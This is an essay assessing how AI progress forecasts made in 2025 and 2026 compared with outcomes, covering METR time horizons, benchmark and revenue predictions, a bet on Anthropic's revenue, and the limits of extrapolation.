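In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought an eight-hour time horizon was plausible by then. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Horizons had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically, but he suspected that o3 had produced a single jump and that growth since then had been closer to the old rate. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. He also cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

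He forecast a best horizon of about 15 or 16 hours in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, on harder tasks, which implies an average doubling time of around 130 days since GPT-5. The progress he forecast was therefore too slow, but not by a wide margin. He may still prove right in giving only about a 25% chance that AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. If the 80% horizon was about 5.4 hours in November, it would have to double about every 82 days to reach a month in time, which is faster than the recent pace.

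On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. In early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. She pointed out that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks in METR's set at least once.

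At the recent pace, METR's figure of 27 hours would rise to about 35 by the end of December. That is within the range Cotra forecast in January and far below the guess that replaced it seven weeks later, in March. The January forecast has therefore held up better on the published numbers, though the March guess may have been closer for the old kind of task, because METR's newer tasks are harder. Greenblatt lowered his chance of fast automation after a few months of slower progress than he had feared, and Cotra raised her forecast after one very good model. In both cases the next results pointed somewhat in the other direction.

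### Who was too slow and who was too fast

Benjamin Todd (2026) scored a wider range of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic.

| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
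|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last or return to the older rate. He often set his forecasts halfway between the two. Progress continued at the faster rate, so assuming a partial slowdown made these forecasts too low. The assumption was still sensible with about a year of data, and a forecaster in the same position should probably make it again.

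Forecasts about mathematics were furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, was about 2054. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, but reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

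The record looks different for claims about jobs. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five, and four had failed: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would be writing 90% of code in 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true.

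Five predictions chosen because they drew attention are a poor sample, and Todd's examples are mostly test scores and revenue, where AI has done especially well. Still, both sets fit the gap between checkable and open-ended work. People who forecast test scores tended to expect slower progress than occurred, while those who predicted that AI would take over whole jobs tended to expect it too soon. Todd adds that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

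Forecasters who expected fast progress on benchmarks have sometimes overestimated it. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, but much too low on revenue. Optimistic forecasters as a group did badly on benchmarks in one year and well in the next.

### The bet on Anthropic's revenue

In May 2026, a critic of extrapolation offered in an online discussion to bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) would be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027, with $20 going to the winner's choice of charity. That revenue had grown from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026, or 6.7-fold a year, and another year of growth at that rate would bring it to $200 billion. The critic was also willing to bet that it wouldn't reach $125 billion by the end of 2026.

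The critic argued that people who knew the business expected revenue far below the trend. Anthropic itself projected about $150 billion for 2029, and outside analysts predicted $200 billion to $241 billion for 2030 or 2031. The trend also becomes absurd fairly soon, since six more years of it would take Anthropic's revenue to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the output of the world economy. The AI Futures Project had made a similar extrapolation of the whole industry's revenue, which reached $100 trillion a year by the end of 2031, and admitted that there was "something silly about this".

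According to Todd, Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion in September 2026. This almost exactly matches the trend, because $30 billion in April growing 6.7-fold a year would reach about $66 billion five months later. But growth slowed after April. Reports had put revenue near $45 billion at the beginning of May, so it grew only about 1.4-fold in the next four months, or roughly threefold a year. At that rate it would be about $90 billion at the end of 2026 and $140 billion in June 2027, and the critic would win both bets.

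The critic is therefore more likely to win the shorter bet, because revenue would have to nearly double between September and the end of December for the critic to lose. The longer bet is still open. The critic loses it if revenue triples between September and June, and revenue would grow about fourfold in that time if the three-year trend continued.

If the critic wins with revenue at $140 billion, extrapolation will have been wrong, but by less than the analysts were. Anthropic would have nearly reached its 2029 target two years early. Revenue would also have more than quadrupled in 14 months, so a critic could win this bet on a slowdown even if growth was still extremely fast. A trend can also hold for one company and not for another. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a report from October that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections.

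### What a correct extrapolation is evidence for

A successful forecast is evidence only against views that predicted something else. At the start of 2025, a forecaster might have given equal weight to three possibilities: that AI would return to its older pace before the end of 2026, that it would do so in 2028 or 2029 as compute growth slowed, and that the faster pace would last beyond 2030. The results of 2026 rule out the first, so the forecaster should now give each of the other two a 50% chance, up from 33%.

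But those results can't help the forecaster choose between the two remaining possibilities, because both implied the same outcome for 2025 and 2026. Telling them apart takes evidence about power, chips, money and how much AI can contribute to its own development. The results affect near-term forecasts more. In this simplified example, which leaves out every other way progress might slow, the chance that the fast pace lasts through 2027 has risen from two-thirds to near certainty.

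The number of correct forecasts also overstates the strength of the record, because FrontierMath scores, programming scores, time horizons and revenue all depend on the same few models from the same few companies. If one change in training produced most of the gains since 2024, a dozen correct forecasts should count as closer to one success than to twelve, and a single slowdown could make later forecasts of all these measures wrong.

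Finally, a forecaster can extrapolate a quantity correctly and still be wrong about how much of it AGI requires. AI Futures Project recounts that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI by 2010, based on when he expected computers to match the human brain's processing power. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar arguments around 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s, which now looks far better than most forecasts of that time. All three expected computing power to keep growing, and it did. Their dates differed by up to 30 years because they made different assumptions about how much computing AGI would take and when it would be available. Nobody can yet check the equivalent assumption about time horizons, since no public model has come close to a horizon of one working year.
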